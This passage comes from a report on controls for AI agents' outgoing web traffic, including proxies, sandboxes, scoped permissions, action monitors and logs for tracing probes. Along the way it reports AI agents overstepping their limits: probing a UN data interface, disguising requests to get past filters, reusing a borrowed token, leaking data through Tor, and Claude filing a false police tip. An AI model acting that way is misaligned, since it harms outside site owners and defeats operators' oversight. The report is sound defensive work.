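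A GET-only rule would block most form submissions, uploads and wiki edits. It would probably have stopped Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, since such forms normally use POST. But it would allow both probes, because requests 2 and 3 use GET.

GET is also read-only only by convention. Under the standard published by the RFC Editor, a site's owner is responsible for ensuring that a GET request doesn't trigger an unsafe action, and the client "cannot be held accountable" for behaviour it did not request. The convention is meant to let search crawlers and programs that load pages in advance follow links without causing harm. It doesn't fit an agent that alters a parameter to see whether the server mishandles it, because that agent is looking for unexpected behaviour.

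The rule also blocks legitimate research, because many data interfaces use POST for queries that only read data. A query with a long list of regions and years may be awkward to fit into a web address, so the interface accepts it in the body of a POST request. The proxy can't use the method to distinguish a POST request that retrieves a table from one that submits a form.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a proposal from the Internet Engineering Task Force, would make that distinction visible. A QUERY request can carry content, as POST does, but the proposal defines it as safe, like GET. An operator could then allow GET and QUERY everywhere and refuse POST. However, the proposal was still a draft in June 2026, and data providers would have to change their interfaces to use it. QUERY would be safe only by convention, so an agent could put a malformed value in a QUERY request as easily as in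 a GET request.

For now, a reasonable compromise is to allow GET requests everywhere and POST requests only to an allowlist of data interfaces. This prevents the agent from submitting forms on sites the operator has never reviewed, but it doesn't stop probes that use GET, which need other rules.

### Checking outgoing requests for known attacks

One of NIST's security controls covers the kind of harm that probing can cause. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-7(9) Restrict Threatening Outgoing Communications Traffic*, an organisation should detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens external systems, and audit the identity of the internal users responsible. NIST calls the detection part "extrusion detection".

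However, the control's guidance gives examples such as denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic, and traffic with forged sender addresses. A few ordinary-looking requests to a digital library resemble neither, so the operator has to decide which web requests count as threatening.

Many organisations may never have implemented SC-7(9). NIST sorts its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The public catalogue Open Security Architecture gives SC-7(9) no baseline label, which suggests that NIST doesn't require it by default. CSF Tools' *SI-4(4): Inbound and Outbound Communications Traffic* places monitoring for unusual traffic in the moderate and high baselines. An organisation could therefore follow those baselines and monitor its outgoing traffic without blocking probes of other people's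 sites.

To block them, the operator can compare decrypted outgoing requests with patterns typical of attacks, as a web application firewall does with requests coming into a website. These patterns include database commands in a parameter, attempts to reach files outside a public folder, and common names for administrative pages. Such a filter might catch request 2 if the altered value resembles a known attack, and request 3 if the page has a common name.

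A filter that blocks requests resembling attacks would miss misconduct carried out through well-formed requests, as in the Victorian case, and would also block some legitimate requests. A search for the surname O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which is also common in attempts to inject database commands, and an agent researching database security will request web addresses that contain suspicious terms.

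Agents may also disguise their requests. Rowan H-J's *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (2026), the original analysis of the traffic to the UN statistics platform, reports that agents obscured some requests to get past a filter that didn't exist. An operator therefore can't expect probes to be in their most recognisable form, even from an agent that has never encountered the operator's filter.

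### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if probes are rare. Suppose an operator's agents send a million requests, of which 10 are probes, and the filter detects 90% of probes but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It would catch 9 probes and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are probes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

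*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the figures above, about 9 of 1,009 alarms are genuine, or 0.9%. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours and finds nine probes. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find only one more probe. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of the rate assumed above.

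The same filter looks much better if it blocks requests automatically, because much of the pessimism about false alarms comes from assuming that somebody must review each one. With automatic blocking, the agents lose about one harmless request in a thousand, and a research agent can often use another source. The filter still misses one of the ten probes.

An agent whose request is blocked may try a different probe, so the operator might want to end the whole task. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 tasks of 100 requests each. If false alarms occur independently, about 950 harmless tasks will have at least one, so ending a task at the first alarm is too harsh. Only about 46 will have two or more. A task with seven probes would almost certainly set off two alarms, so ending tasks at the second alarm would spare most of those 950 harmless tasks and still stop the one that is probing.

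In practice, alarms aren't independent. An agent reading about database security may set off several false alarms in a row, and an agent that has disguised one probe successfully can disguise the next in the same way, so the real results would be worse than 46 harmless tasks and near-certain detection. Operators can measure false alarms fairly easily by running the filter on ordinary research traffic before letting it block anything.

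### Limits on volume and errors

A request limit can be enforced without detecting an attack. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) reports an early example, when ChatGPT could open at most ten web addresses per prompt. The seven probes in the University of New Mexico case would fit within that limit. A limit below seven would stop many agents from reading enough sources to answer an ordinary question, and a browser may exceed it while loading one page.

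Limits work better against heavy traffic, but their effect depends on the period over which requests are counted. Rowan H-J counts at least 16,500 scans of the UN platform over 68 days, an average of only about 10 an hour. A person using an interactive chart can easily generate ten requests in a minute, so an hourly limit that allows normal browsing would not have affected traffic at that average rate. Some hours were probably busier, and a limit might have caught those.

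A daily limit of 100 requests per site would have done more, capping the agents at 6,800 requests over the same period, about 41% of the recorded total. The operator would have to apply the limit to all its agents together, because the daily average of about 243 requests, spread over 50 tasks, is only about five per task.

It would also have to count requests against the right site. These scans went through urlquery.net, so counting by destination alone would have assigned them to the scanning service and none to the UN. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026) proposes that operators check an agent's outgoing addresses before sending them, including any nested inside others, which would help identify the final destination.

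The number of failed requests may be a better signal than the total number of requests. Reading published statistics should produce few errors, while an agent guessing field names in a data interface will produce many. An operator could block a site for the rest of a task after five errors. If every probe in the New Mexico case had produced an error, this rule would have prevented the last two. It would have interrupted prolonged guessing much sooner.

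The rule depends on how the website reports errors. A server may respond to an invalid value with a "no results" page and a success code, so a simple error count would not include the failure. A site with many broken links may also use up an agent's allowance even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Stopping when a site refuses

A stricter rule stops the agent as soon as a site refuses a request. The refusal may be a status code for forbidden access or too many requests, or it may be a login page. The operator can't know in advance which paths an outside site permits, but a refusal provides some of that information. An agent on a research task seems to have little reason to keep testing a page after the site has refused a request for it.

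The attacks that Cable and colleagues reported followed failed attempts at normal retrieval. A rule that stopped the agents after those failures could have prevented the attacks, provided the failures were recognisable refusals. In the statistics example, the office's server responds to request 1 with a normal page that lacks its table, which is not a recognisable refusal, so the rule would not stop request 2. If the server then rejects request 2, the rule stops request 3.

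The rule would also block some good alternatives. Many sites refuse automated visitors on their web pages but offer the same data through a documented interface, sometimes at the same host. The operator might make an exception for that interface, since the site's owner would prefer it. If a site is temporarily overloaded, a delay would be more sensible than a ban for the rest of the task.

Every tool has to share one record of refusals. Otherwise a refusal to the fetch function won't stop the browser from trying again, and another agent working for the same operator may start over. Keeping the record in the inspecting proxy solves this for traffic that passes through it, but a feature that runs on a model provider's servers would need its own record.

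### Reading stored copies

Stored copies, such as the text in a search index, let an agent read a page without contacting the original site. This protects the site only if the service never fetches pages on demand. Some archives and search tools visit the site when they have no stored copy, so an agent can send requests through them to any address they haven't stored. An operator who wants to prevent probing has to turn off live fetching and test this by having the agent request a new page on a site they own.

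The age of a copy matters little for old statistics, so last year's unemployment rate should still be correct in a copy made last month. That copy includes the table only if the crawler also saved the data that the page's scripts load.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that keeps live access but restricts the addresses an agent can open. OpenAI designed it to prevent data leaks. An attacker may persuade an agent to put someone's private information into a web address, and the site that receives the request can then record that information. The rule works as follows:

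1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses it finds on the public web.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for exactly the same address in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user, who can choose to open it.

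An address that was public before a conversation began is unlikely to contain secrets from it. OpenAI prefers checking for this to keeping a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and partly because strict lists produce so many warnings that users may click through without reading them.

The rule may also block probes, although OpenAI doesn't present it that way. Request 2 contains a value that the agent invented, so a crawler is unlikely to have found that exact address. Request 3 goes to a page with no public link. The rule would probably refuse both, without anyone having to predict what a probe looks like. It would also allow the legitimate lookup in request 1 if the crawler has recorded that address. None of the host-based rules could allow that lookup while blocking both probes.

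However, the agent also invents many legitimate addresses. Suppose the statistics office has figures for 400 regions and 20 years. One table then has 8,000 possible addresses, and the crawler may have recorded only the few that other pages link to. An agent that correctly fills in an uncommon region would get the same refusal as one that puts a malformed value in the address.

The table shows what would happen if an operator applied the rule to every request, including those a page sends in the background.

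| What the agent wants to open | Is the exact address likely to be in the record? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A published report | Yes | It opens |
| A form that puts its fields in the address | Only for combinations that someone has linked to | Many valid searches fail |
| A form that sends its fields by POST | The address may be, but the record doesn't cover the fields | The rule can't check what the agent enters |
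| A documented data interface | Rarely, because each query has its own address | Most valid queries fail |
| An interactive dashboard | The page is, but many of its background requests aren't | The page opens without its data |
| A malformed value or an unlinked administrative page | No | The probe fails |

An agent can still probe a site with POST requests by sending them to the same public address each time and changing a value in the content. An operator would therefore have to combine the rule with a limit on POST. An agent under both restrictions can read most linked pages but can't use many of the data services that a statistics researcher would want.

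Access to some of those services could be restored. Many data interfaces have a machine-readable description of their parameters, and some also list the valid values. A fetch tool could use the site owner's lists to allow any listed region and year, including new combinations, and refuse everything else. Smaller sites may not publish such a description, and dashboards often have none.

An address can also become public because someone other than the site's owner posted it. Rowan H-J reports that a page on a public wiki listed the exact addresses used in some of the UN scans. A crawler that visited that page could record the addresses even though the UN had never published them. To protect against probing, an operator could count an address as public only if the site itself links to it. The record would then be smaller but would better reflect the owner's intentions.

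OpenAI's option of asking the user is also weak here, because the warning is about the link sharing private information from the conversation. A user who examines request 2 will see a region, a year and perhaps an odd-looking value, but nothing private, and may reasonably decide to open it. An operator who adopts the rule to prevent probing should either refuse unknown addresses outright or warn the user that the request may be probing the website.

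The rule also has to cover every route by which an agent can send data. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism, Safe Url, applies to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, its research agent. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who has tested ChatGPT's protections since 2023 calls the new version a significant improvement but not a complete fix. The researcher found that OpenAI had left an earlier version out of its macOS and iOS apps, and warns that developers may not use the new one everywhere.

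OpenAI describes the rule as a protection for ChatGPT and its agent features. The agents on the Australian government sites were in internal training and evaluation, so OpenAI's incidents from later in 2026 don't show that the rule fails. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how many invented addresses the rule stops or how many useful addresses it refuses. An operator could estimate both by checking its own agents' past requests against a crawler's record.

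### Whether blocking makes agents behave worse

All these rules make an agent's tasks fail more often, and agents in the published cases behaved worst after failures. A stricter proxy might therefore cause the behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

Some evidence supports this. Cable and colleagues recorded escalation, and Rowan H-J reports that agents gradually refined their methods to get more data from each scan. A restriction can also lead an agent to use another route, such as urlquery.net, which may be harder for the operator to monitor.

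It is less clear whether restrictions make agents more likely to probe. The records cover agents that kept trying, but an agent that was refused and told its user the data was unavailable might never have used the scanning service, so it might be missing from the records. Without the number of agents that stopped, nobody can calculate how often a failure leads to an attack. Task difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, because an unusual interface makes data harder to retrieve and makes an agent more likely to experiment with the interface.

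An agent may respond differently depending on who refuses its request. It may treat a website's refusal as a technical problem and look for another way to get the data, whereas a refusal from the operator's proxy, with a reason, gives it an explicit instruction it can follow. OpenAI's rule uses such a message to tell the agent to try another way of completing the request, but wording this open-ended could also encourage a workaround. A safer message would list the sources that remain available and state that the agent may report the figure as missing.

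An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could set up their own statistics sites and give many agents the same lookups. Some agents would get an unexplained connection error, others a refusal with a reason, and others a refusal with an approved alternative. The researchers would then count the probes, the attempts to use outside services, and the tasks honestly abandoned in each group. A group with unrestricted access would show how much probing occurs without a block.

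Until someone runs it, operators have good reason to close relays before they tighten the other rules. An agent with no other route may still become more persistent after a refusal, but its extra attempts must go through the same proxy. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop, which Claude lacked in Anthropic's January 2026 incident.

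## Limiting the agent's software and tools while it runs

A proxy can check only the requests that reach it, and it usually can't tell which program on the agent's machine sent them. An operator can fix both problems on that machine, and can also limit the kinds of requests the agent can make by choosing which tools the model gets.

### A sandbox with one way out

On Linux, an operator can force the agent's traffic through a proxy by running its command line in a sandbox:

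1. The runtime creates a network namespace, a private set of network connections that starts with no route to the internet.
2. It adds a single route, which leads to the operator's proxy.
3. It starts the agent's command line inside the namespace. Any program that the command line starts is inside it too, as are the programs that those programs start.
4. If a script tries to connect directly to the statistics office, the connection fails because there is no route. The script can reach the office only through the proxy.

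Removing a network route stops even programs that ignore the proxy setting from using it. Step 3 matters because one command may start an installer, which starts Python, which starts a browser, and no operator could list all of these programs in advance.

A program can hide data in the names it looks up, so the sandbox in Coder's *Agent Firewall* contains a dummy DNS server by default. The dummy server helps more against leaks than against probes, since a lookup doesn't reach the website itself. Cloudflare's development tool uses another design, in which a helper process inside the container's namespace redirects matching traffic to a program that checks it. The software in the container then needs no proxy setting, but the operator has to block any traffic that the redirect rules miss.

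Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. For this reason, InfoQ (2026) says that safe use of agents in production often requires small virtual machines or a separate kernel layer. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately built into containers. A model can also act outside a sandbox without breaking out of it if one of its tools runs outside.

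### Tools outside the sandbox

Many agents get some of their tools from separate programs called tool servers, which often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent calls a tool server to fetch a page, the server makes the web request. If the server runs outside the sandbox, the request goes out over the server's own connection and never reaches the proxy. Requests also bypass the proxy if the agent controls a browser that the user had already opened.

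The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code in an environment that GitHub hosts, has a gap of this kind. GitHub says the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, a command line. The table assumes that the statistics office isn't on the firewall's allowlist.

| How the agent sends request 3 | Does the firewall apply? |
|---|---|
| A command or script that it runs through the Bash tool | Yes |
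| An MCP server that fetches web pages | No |
| A program that a configured setup step started | No |
| Any program outside the GitHub Actions environment | No |

GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution. An operator can address the MCP gap by removing MCP servers that fetch pages or running them behind a separate egress control.

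Copilot's command-line version, which runs on the user's computer, has a local sandbox in preview with wider coverage. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a page on a personal site, describes how this sandbox restricts shell commands, built-in searches and local MCP servers. A local sandbox cannot restrict a remote MCP server, because that server runs on someone else's machine.

In the cloud agent's firewall, approving a domain also approves all of its subdomains, so an entry for the statistics office's main domain might allow access to a staff login site. A rule for a web address covers only one path and everything below it. If the operator approves only the folder of public tables, the firewall will block request 3 but allow request 2, which uses the same path as a normal lookup.

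### Rules for one program

Suppose the operator wants to let the agent's lookup program reach the statistics office, but not let scripts that the agent writes do so. An ordinary network firewall can't tell the two apart because their traffic comes from the same machine.

NemoClaw, which runs the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, has rules that specify the calling program. According to NVIDIA, it identifies the program by finding the file behind the running process and checking that file's hash. A different program with the same name as an approved one would therefore fail the check.

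The table compares a network-wide rule that allows the host with a NemoClaw-style rule that allows only GET requests from the lookup program to the folder of public tables.

| Request | Network-wide rule | Program rule: lookup program sends it | Program rule: Python script sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal lookup | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| 2. Altered value | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
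| 3. Administrative page | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |

Naming the program in the rule stops the agent's own scripts from contacting the office, but it doesn't stop request 2 if the lookup program will send any value. The rule is much less effective if the approved program is a general-purpose downloader, because a script may be able to start the downloader and give it an address. Approving Python creates a similar problem, as it does in application control.

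The program that enforces the rules also needs protection from the agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's runtime to an operating system's kernel and the model to an untrusted user. They tested four agents, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw, and found that several protections failed in practice. In all four, the file-access checks ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so a flaw in that code could undermine the checks. They also found that many of the weaknesses have established remedies in operating-system security, such as separating privileges.

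Windows now has such controls. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, a Python process that an agent starts can normally use whatever the employee's account can reach, unless another control blocks it. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October 2026, let a developer set narrower permissions in a configuration file. Windows then applies them to a container around the agent's process, while the employee's browser keeps its usual access. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* adds that Windows can tag the processes an agent starts, which would help a filter distinguish the agent's copy of Python from the employee's.

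It is less certain how well MXC limits which websites an agent can reach. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that process containers, the lightest type, would restrict access to network domains. But that month Microsoft listed host filtering as not yet supported on Windows, and warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. MXC could send traffic through a proxy, and Varlock's *MXC (Windows)* explains how to force web traffic through one on the same computer. A company should test host filtering on its own machines before relying on it, and keep the allowlist in a proxy until then.

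Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes MXC's three modes. Enforcement blocks forbidden operations, Learning blocks and records them, and Permissive records them but lets them through. Permissive can help an operator find out what an agent needs before writing strict rules, but it also lets the agent probe websites during the trial, so Learning is the better choice for an agent with internet access.

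Clubic also reports that administrators will soon be able to use Intune to set their own restrictions on process containers, but the containers would still do the blocking.

### Tools that can do only one thing

Listing forbidden commands is an unreliable way to restrict an agent that has a command line. According to Rashidi's summary, ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A command line offers so many ways to do the same thing that an administrator is unlikely to think of them all.

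It is safer to give the agent a function that returns a named dataset. For the unemployment rate, the agent would supply the name of the dataset, a region and a year. The function would then work as follows:

1. It looks up the dataset's name in a table that the operator has prepared, which contains the address of the office's data interface.
2. It compares the region and year with the office's published lists and rejects any other value.
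3. It builds the web address and sends the request from a server that may contact only the office.
4. It returns the figure, or a plain statement that the figure isn't available.

Request 2 fails at step 2. The agent can't express request 3, because no combination of a dataset, a region and a year refers to an administrative page. If the office has 50 datasets, 400 regions and 20 years of figures, the function can send at most 50 × 400 × 20 = 400,000 different requests, and the site's owner intends the public to make all of them. This makes the rule much easier to write, because nobody has to describe what a probe looks like.

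Step 4 also removes an incentive to probe, because an agent that receives only "not available" learns very little compared with what it could learn from a server's error messages and delays.

The function protects the office only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent with a networked command line can bypass the function when it fails. The operator can still let the agent use Python for analysis by running Python in a sandbox with no network connection and having the function deliver the data as a file.

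Functions that accept free text are weaker. A search box has to accept the apostrophe in O'Brien, so the operator must again decide which unusual text is harmless. Someone also has to write and maintain a function for each source, so this approach does not suit an agent that has to find unfamiliar sites. But it is probably the most effective runtime control for a company whose agents use the same few data sources every day.

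A browser is hard to restrict this way because a click can trigger almost any action. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks web requests rather than the clicks behind them. Its designers reason that an agent can change something on a website only by sending it a request.

### Permissions that end with the task

An agent's needs differ from one task to the next, so its permissions can too. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) shows how a user can name the tools that Copilot may use in a single run, and trust a folder for that session only. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that grants permissions for parts of a task and cancels each one as soon as the agent finishes the part that needed it.

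To prevent probing, a permission also has to name websites and actions. Let *H* be the permitted sites, *A* the permitted actions, and *t*₀ and *t*₁ the start and end times. A request *r* at time *t* may go ahead only if

host(*r*) ∈ *H*, action(*r*) ∈ *A*, and *t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₁

For the unemployment lookup, *H* contains the statistics office, *A* contains reading published tables, and ten minutes is long enough.

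A security tester's agent is harder to restrict because it is supposed to send requests like 2 and 3. Suppose a bus company hires a security firm to test its booking site, and the firm uses an agent. The firm could issue the permission in these steps:

1. The bus company names the site and agrees in writing to the test.
2. The firm gives the bus company a random code to publish in the domain's DNS records, then looks the code up. A stranger to the domain could not have published it.
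3. The firm finds out who runs the server. If a software vendor hosts the booking system, control of the domain doesn't show that the vendor has agreed, so the firm asks the vendor separately.
4. The firm issues a permission for that site at its current numeric addresses, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The agent may alter form values and request unlinked pages, but it may not change bookings or log in with passwords it finds.
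5. A proxy on the agent's only route enforces the permission, and the runtime cancels it when the task ends.

On Tuesday afternoon the agent finds a link to a payment company's server. The proxy refuses the connection because the server isn't in *H*. The agent can ask for wider permission, but the firm has to repeat the first four steps with the payment company before granting it.

The proxy can enforce the limits on sites and times exactly, but not all of the limits on actions. An altered form value might change a real booking even if the agent sent it only to test the form. The bus company can avoid this by providing a copy of the site with invented bookings.

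In the exercise where Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real domain, if the permission had listed only the name, the proxy would have treated the real website as the authorised target. The ownership check in step 2 would have exposed the mistake, because Irregular could not have published a code on a stranger's domain. If the simulated server had a private address, the addresses in step 4 would also have helped, because the proxy would have refused the real site's public address. A simpler precaution is to give fictional targets names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

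The check has to come from outside the model. According to OpenAI, the models in that exercise had been told they had no internet access, so they had good reason to treat any site they could reach as simulated.

### Approval by a person

A person can make judgements that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a site's owner has really agreed to a test. Someone reviewing Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police would have known that a language model had no information about a homicide, even though Claude had filled in the form correctly.

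Having a person approve every request is slow, however. If a task needs 100 requests and each takes 30 seconds to review, the approver spends 50 minutes on a lookup that the user could have done alone. Rashidi cites a review of 290 misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, which found that agents routinely had either unrestricted access to files or workflows that stopped constantly for approval. It makes more sense to require approval only before the agent contacts a new site, submits a form or widens its permissions.

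The approver also needs to see the request as the proxy received it, because the agent's own summary of request 2 might be "checking another year". The screen could highlight what changed since the last successful request. A malformed value in a long address is much easier to notice when it is the only part highlighted.

Someone other than the user should decide on unusual requests, since the user wants the figure and has little reason to refuse. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a similar rule, under which the person who asked for a code change can't approve the agent's work. By contrast, GitHub by default lets a repository's administrators add sites to the cloud agent's firewall, although an organisation's owners can turn this off.

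### Action monitors

An action monitor is a program or second model that reviews an agent's actions and can flag or block them. It can review every action and, unlike a simple filter, compare each one with the user's request. For example, if the user asked for an unemployment rate, the monitor could flag an attempt to open an administrative page.

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, tested a monitor designed to stop hijacked agents. It records where the agent got each value in a tool call, such as the user's prompt or an email from a stranger, and then applies up to three checks:

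1. A classifier compares the sequence of actions and the origin of the values with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. If the action is ambiguous, the monitor checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against those in earlier harmless runs and considers whether they came from trusted sources.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a second language model compares the action with the user's request and decides.

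On two existing sets of test tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections but wrongly blocked 4.9% of benign runs.

The figure of 49 per thousand is uncertain because the test included only 126 benign runs across seven agents, an average of 18 each. The overall figure is the average of the agents' individual rates, so one more blocked run for a typical agent would raise it by about eight per thousand. On a larger set that Sequeira and colleagues built, with 3,299 benign runs, the best version wrongly blocked about 36 per thousand.

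Neither result shows how well the monitor would stop probing, which is a different threat. Agent-Sentry's first check relies on an injected action using at least one value from an untrusted source. In request 2, nobody has hijacked the agent, and the model may have invented the altered value itself. More importantly, Agent-Sentry reviews only tools that change something, such as sending an email or making a payment. It treats fetching a page as retrieval, so it wouldn't check requests 2 and 3 if the agent made them with a fetch function.

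An operator could adapt the third check by having the second model review page requests as well. The reviewing model would need the user's question, the requests so far and the site's responses. It might detect that request 2 follows a missing table and does not help find last year's figure. This seems promising, but it needs its own test with live agents that probe during ordinary lookups. Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so their results can't show what an agent does after the monitor blocks it.

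### Instructions and refusals

Operators often start by telling the model not to probe outside websites. Pirch and colleagues describe the written guidance in the agents they studied as suggestions, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. The model's input contains both the operator's instructions and text from strangers' web pages, and nothing outside the model checks whether its next action follows the instructions. Podala Narasimha therefore considers instructions good practice but no guarantee.

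The wording of an agent's instructions still matters. In most of the published lookup cases, there was no sign that an outsider had taken over the agent, so a clear instruction might have changed what it did. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks its incident may have happened partly because it gave its agents no instructions on internet use. It could have told them that they were allowed to download tools but not to create accounts, publish files or contact anyone.

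A useful instruction for a research agent specifies which sources it may read and what to do when they fail. "Find last year's unemployment rate" leaves the agent to decide how hard to try. The operator could add that the agent must use only published pages and documented interfaces, must not test how a site handles unusual input, and may report the figure as missing. These additions take almost no effort to write, and the operator can also use them to draft the task's permission.

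The model may also refuse to probe unless instructed to. This has two advantages over the other controls. First, the model may have information about a request's purpose before sending it, while a proxy receives the same bytes whether the agent mistyped or is testing the server. Second, a refusal also works outside the operator's sandbox, such as in a browser in a vendor's data centre.

However, refusals depend on the model identifying an action as risky. In RedCode, a benchmark of 19 models summarised by Rashidi, agents were more likely to reject risky operating-system actions than code with subtle flaws. A probe in the middle of a routine lookup may be closer to the subtle case, because nothing in the user's request suggests an attack. AISI's results also varied greatly between models. Most operators don't train the model they use, and a vendor may replace it in an update, so they need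 to retest its behaviour whenever the version changes.

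## Detecting, stopping and tracing a probe

Some probes will get past the proxy, the sandbox and the model's own refusals, and the operator may learn of one only from a complaint. Suppose the statistics office emails the operator that someone at the operator's network address requested an administrative page at 10:14. The operator then has to find out which agent sent that request, who gave the agent its task, what else the agent sent, and whether it is still running.

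### From a complaint to an agent

No single system holds all of these facts. The table lists the records the operator needs if the agent sent request 3 from a Python script.

| Record | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task and responsible person | Task 4471, which an economist started at 10:12 | Runtime |
| Agent identity | Research agent 12 and its model version | Runtime |
| Tool call | A command that starts a Python script | Runtime |
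| Process | Python, its process number, and the program that started it | Operating system |
| Destination | The office's host name and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the full web address | Proxy |
| Time | 10:14:07, from a synchronised clock | All three |
| Proxy decision | Allowed, under the rule for official statistics sites | Proxy |

With these records, the operator can work backwards:

1. The office supplies the time, source address and path of the request.
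2. The proxy's log links the request to a connection from one sandbox.
3. The operating system's log links the connection to a process. This log has to include each process's start time, because systems reuse process numbers.
4. The runtime's log links the process to the tool call that started it, directly or through other programs.
5. The same log links the tool call to the agent, the task and the person who assigned it.

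The search fails if two neighbouring logs have no value in common. A simple precaution is to run each task in its own sandbox, with its own internal address. The proxy can then record the task number with every request, including those from scripts. The operator needs steps 3 and 4 only to explain how the agent sent a request.

A log of users' prompts would leave out most of what agents do. The identity-security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. The count appears in an article that BeyondTrust sponsored and Lebanon24 relayed.

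In ITPro, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises operators to log every action at system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and never to rely on the agent's own account. It also helps to log requests that the proxy refused, because an agent blocked from one administrative page may have reached another.

Detailed logs are a risk because web addresses and form contents may include passwords or access keys. The operator can store a hash of each key instead of the key itself. If a site's owner later reports that someone misused a particular key, the operator can hash that key and search the logs for that hash.

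### Shared addresses and borrowed services

All the agents behind a proxy normally share its public IP address, so the address in the office's complaint identifies the operator but not the agent. Suppose 50 agents together send the office five requests a second, and the two organisations' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction. The time in the complaint could then match any of about 20 requests in a four-second window. Probably only one of them is for the administrative page, so the operator can pick it out if the proxy recorded full URLs, but has no good way to do so if it recorded only host names.

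The source port, a number that distinguishes one connection from another at the same address, would narrow the search. But many web servers don't record it by default, and a proxy that decrypts traffic may send several agents' requests over one connection.

Requests sent through an outside service are harder to trace. If the agent sends request 3 through urlquery.net, the office and the operator can't match their logs unless the operator also recorded the address the agent asked the service to open. The office would probably complain to urlquery.net, which may not know who the operator is.

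A borrowed credential can lead investigators to the wrong organisation. According to OpenAI, the token that GPT-5.6 Sol reused in AISI's test was for GitHub. A log that identifies users by token would attribute the model's actions to the token's owner.

A vendor that hosts the agent also holds the record of its tool calls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notices. To help trace a probe, the contract should specify how long the vendor keeps request logs and how soon it will provide them after a complaint.

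Signed requests would help a site identify the operator, but they don't replace the operator's own records. An operator can also reserve one public IP address for its agents, so that a site's owner can at least tell agent traffic from staff traffic.

### How long discovery took

In three of the published cases, there are dates for both the agent's action and its discovery.

| Case | Agent acted | Operator noticed | Delay before noticing | First notice to the affected organisation |
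|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security test | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Before AISI published its report |
| Medicare statistics service | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police form | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |

AISI noticed its incident because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Although the response was quick, the agents had been acting outside their scope since 25 July.

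The alert depended on an unusual route, so this kind of monitoring would be much less likely to detect a research agent that probes a statistics site over an ordinary web connection. AISI is now adding evaluation-specific monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI had learnt of the access in August, so the email came between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had learnt to inform people sooner, "even with partial information", and would now notify those affected immediately.

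The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the Philadelphia police's dates for the false homicide tip. The police attribute the discovery date to Anthropic. Anthropic told them about the tip nine days after discovering it and 81 days after it was submitted. The police website had treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the department had no reason to look for a language model behind it.

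Companies that delete their logs after 30 days would have had little left to search in either of the last two cases. Even 90 days may be too short. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Storing full web addresses for a year costs more than storing host names, but an operator can limit the cost by keeping full addresses only for agents' traffic.

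### What a stop order cuts off

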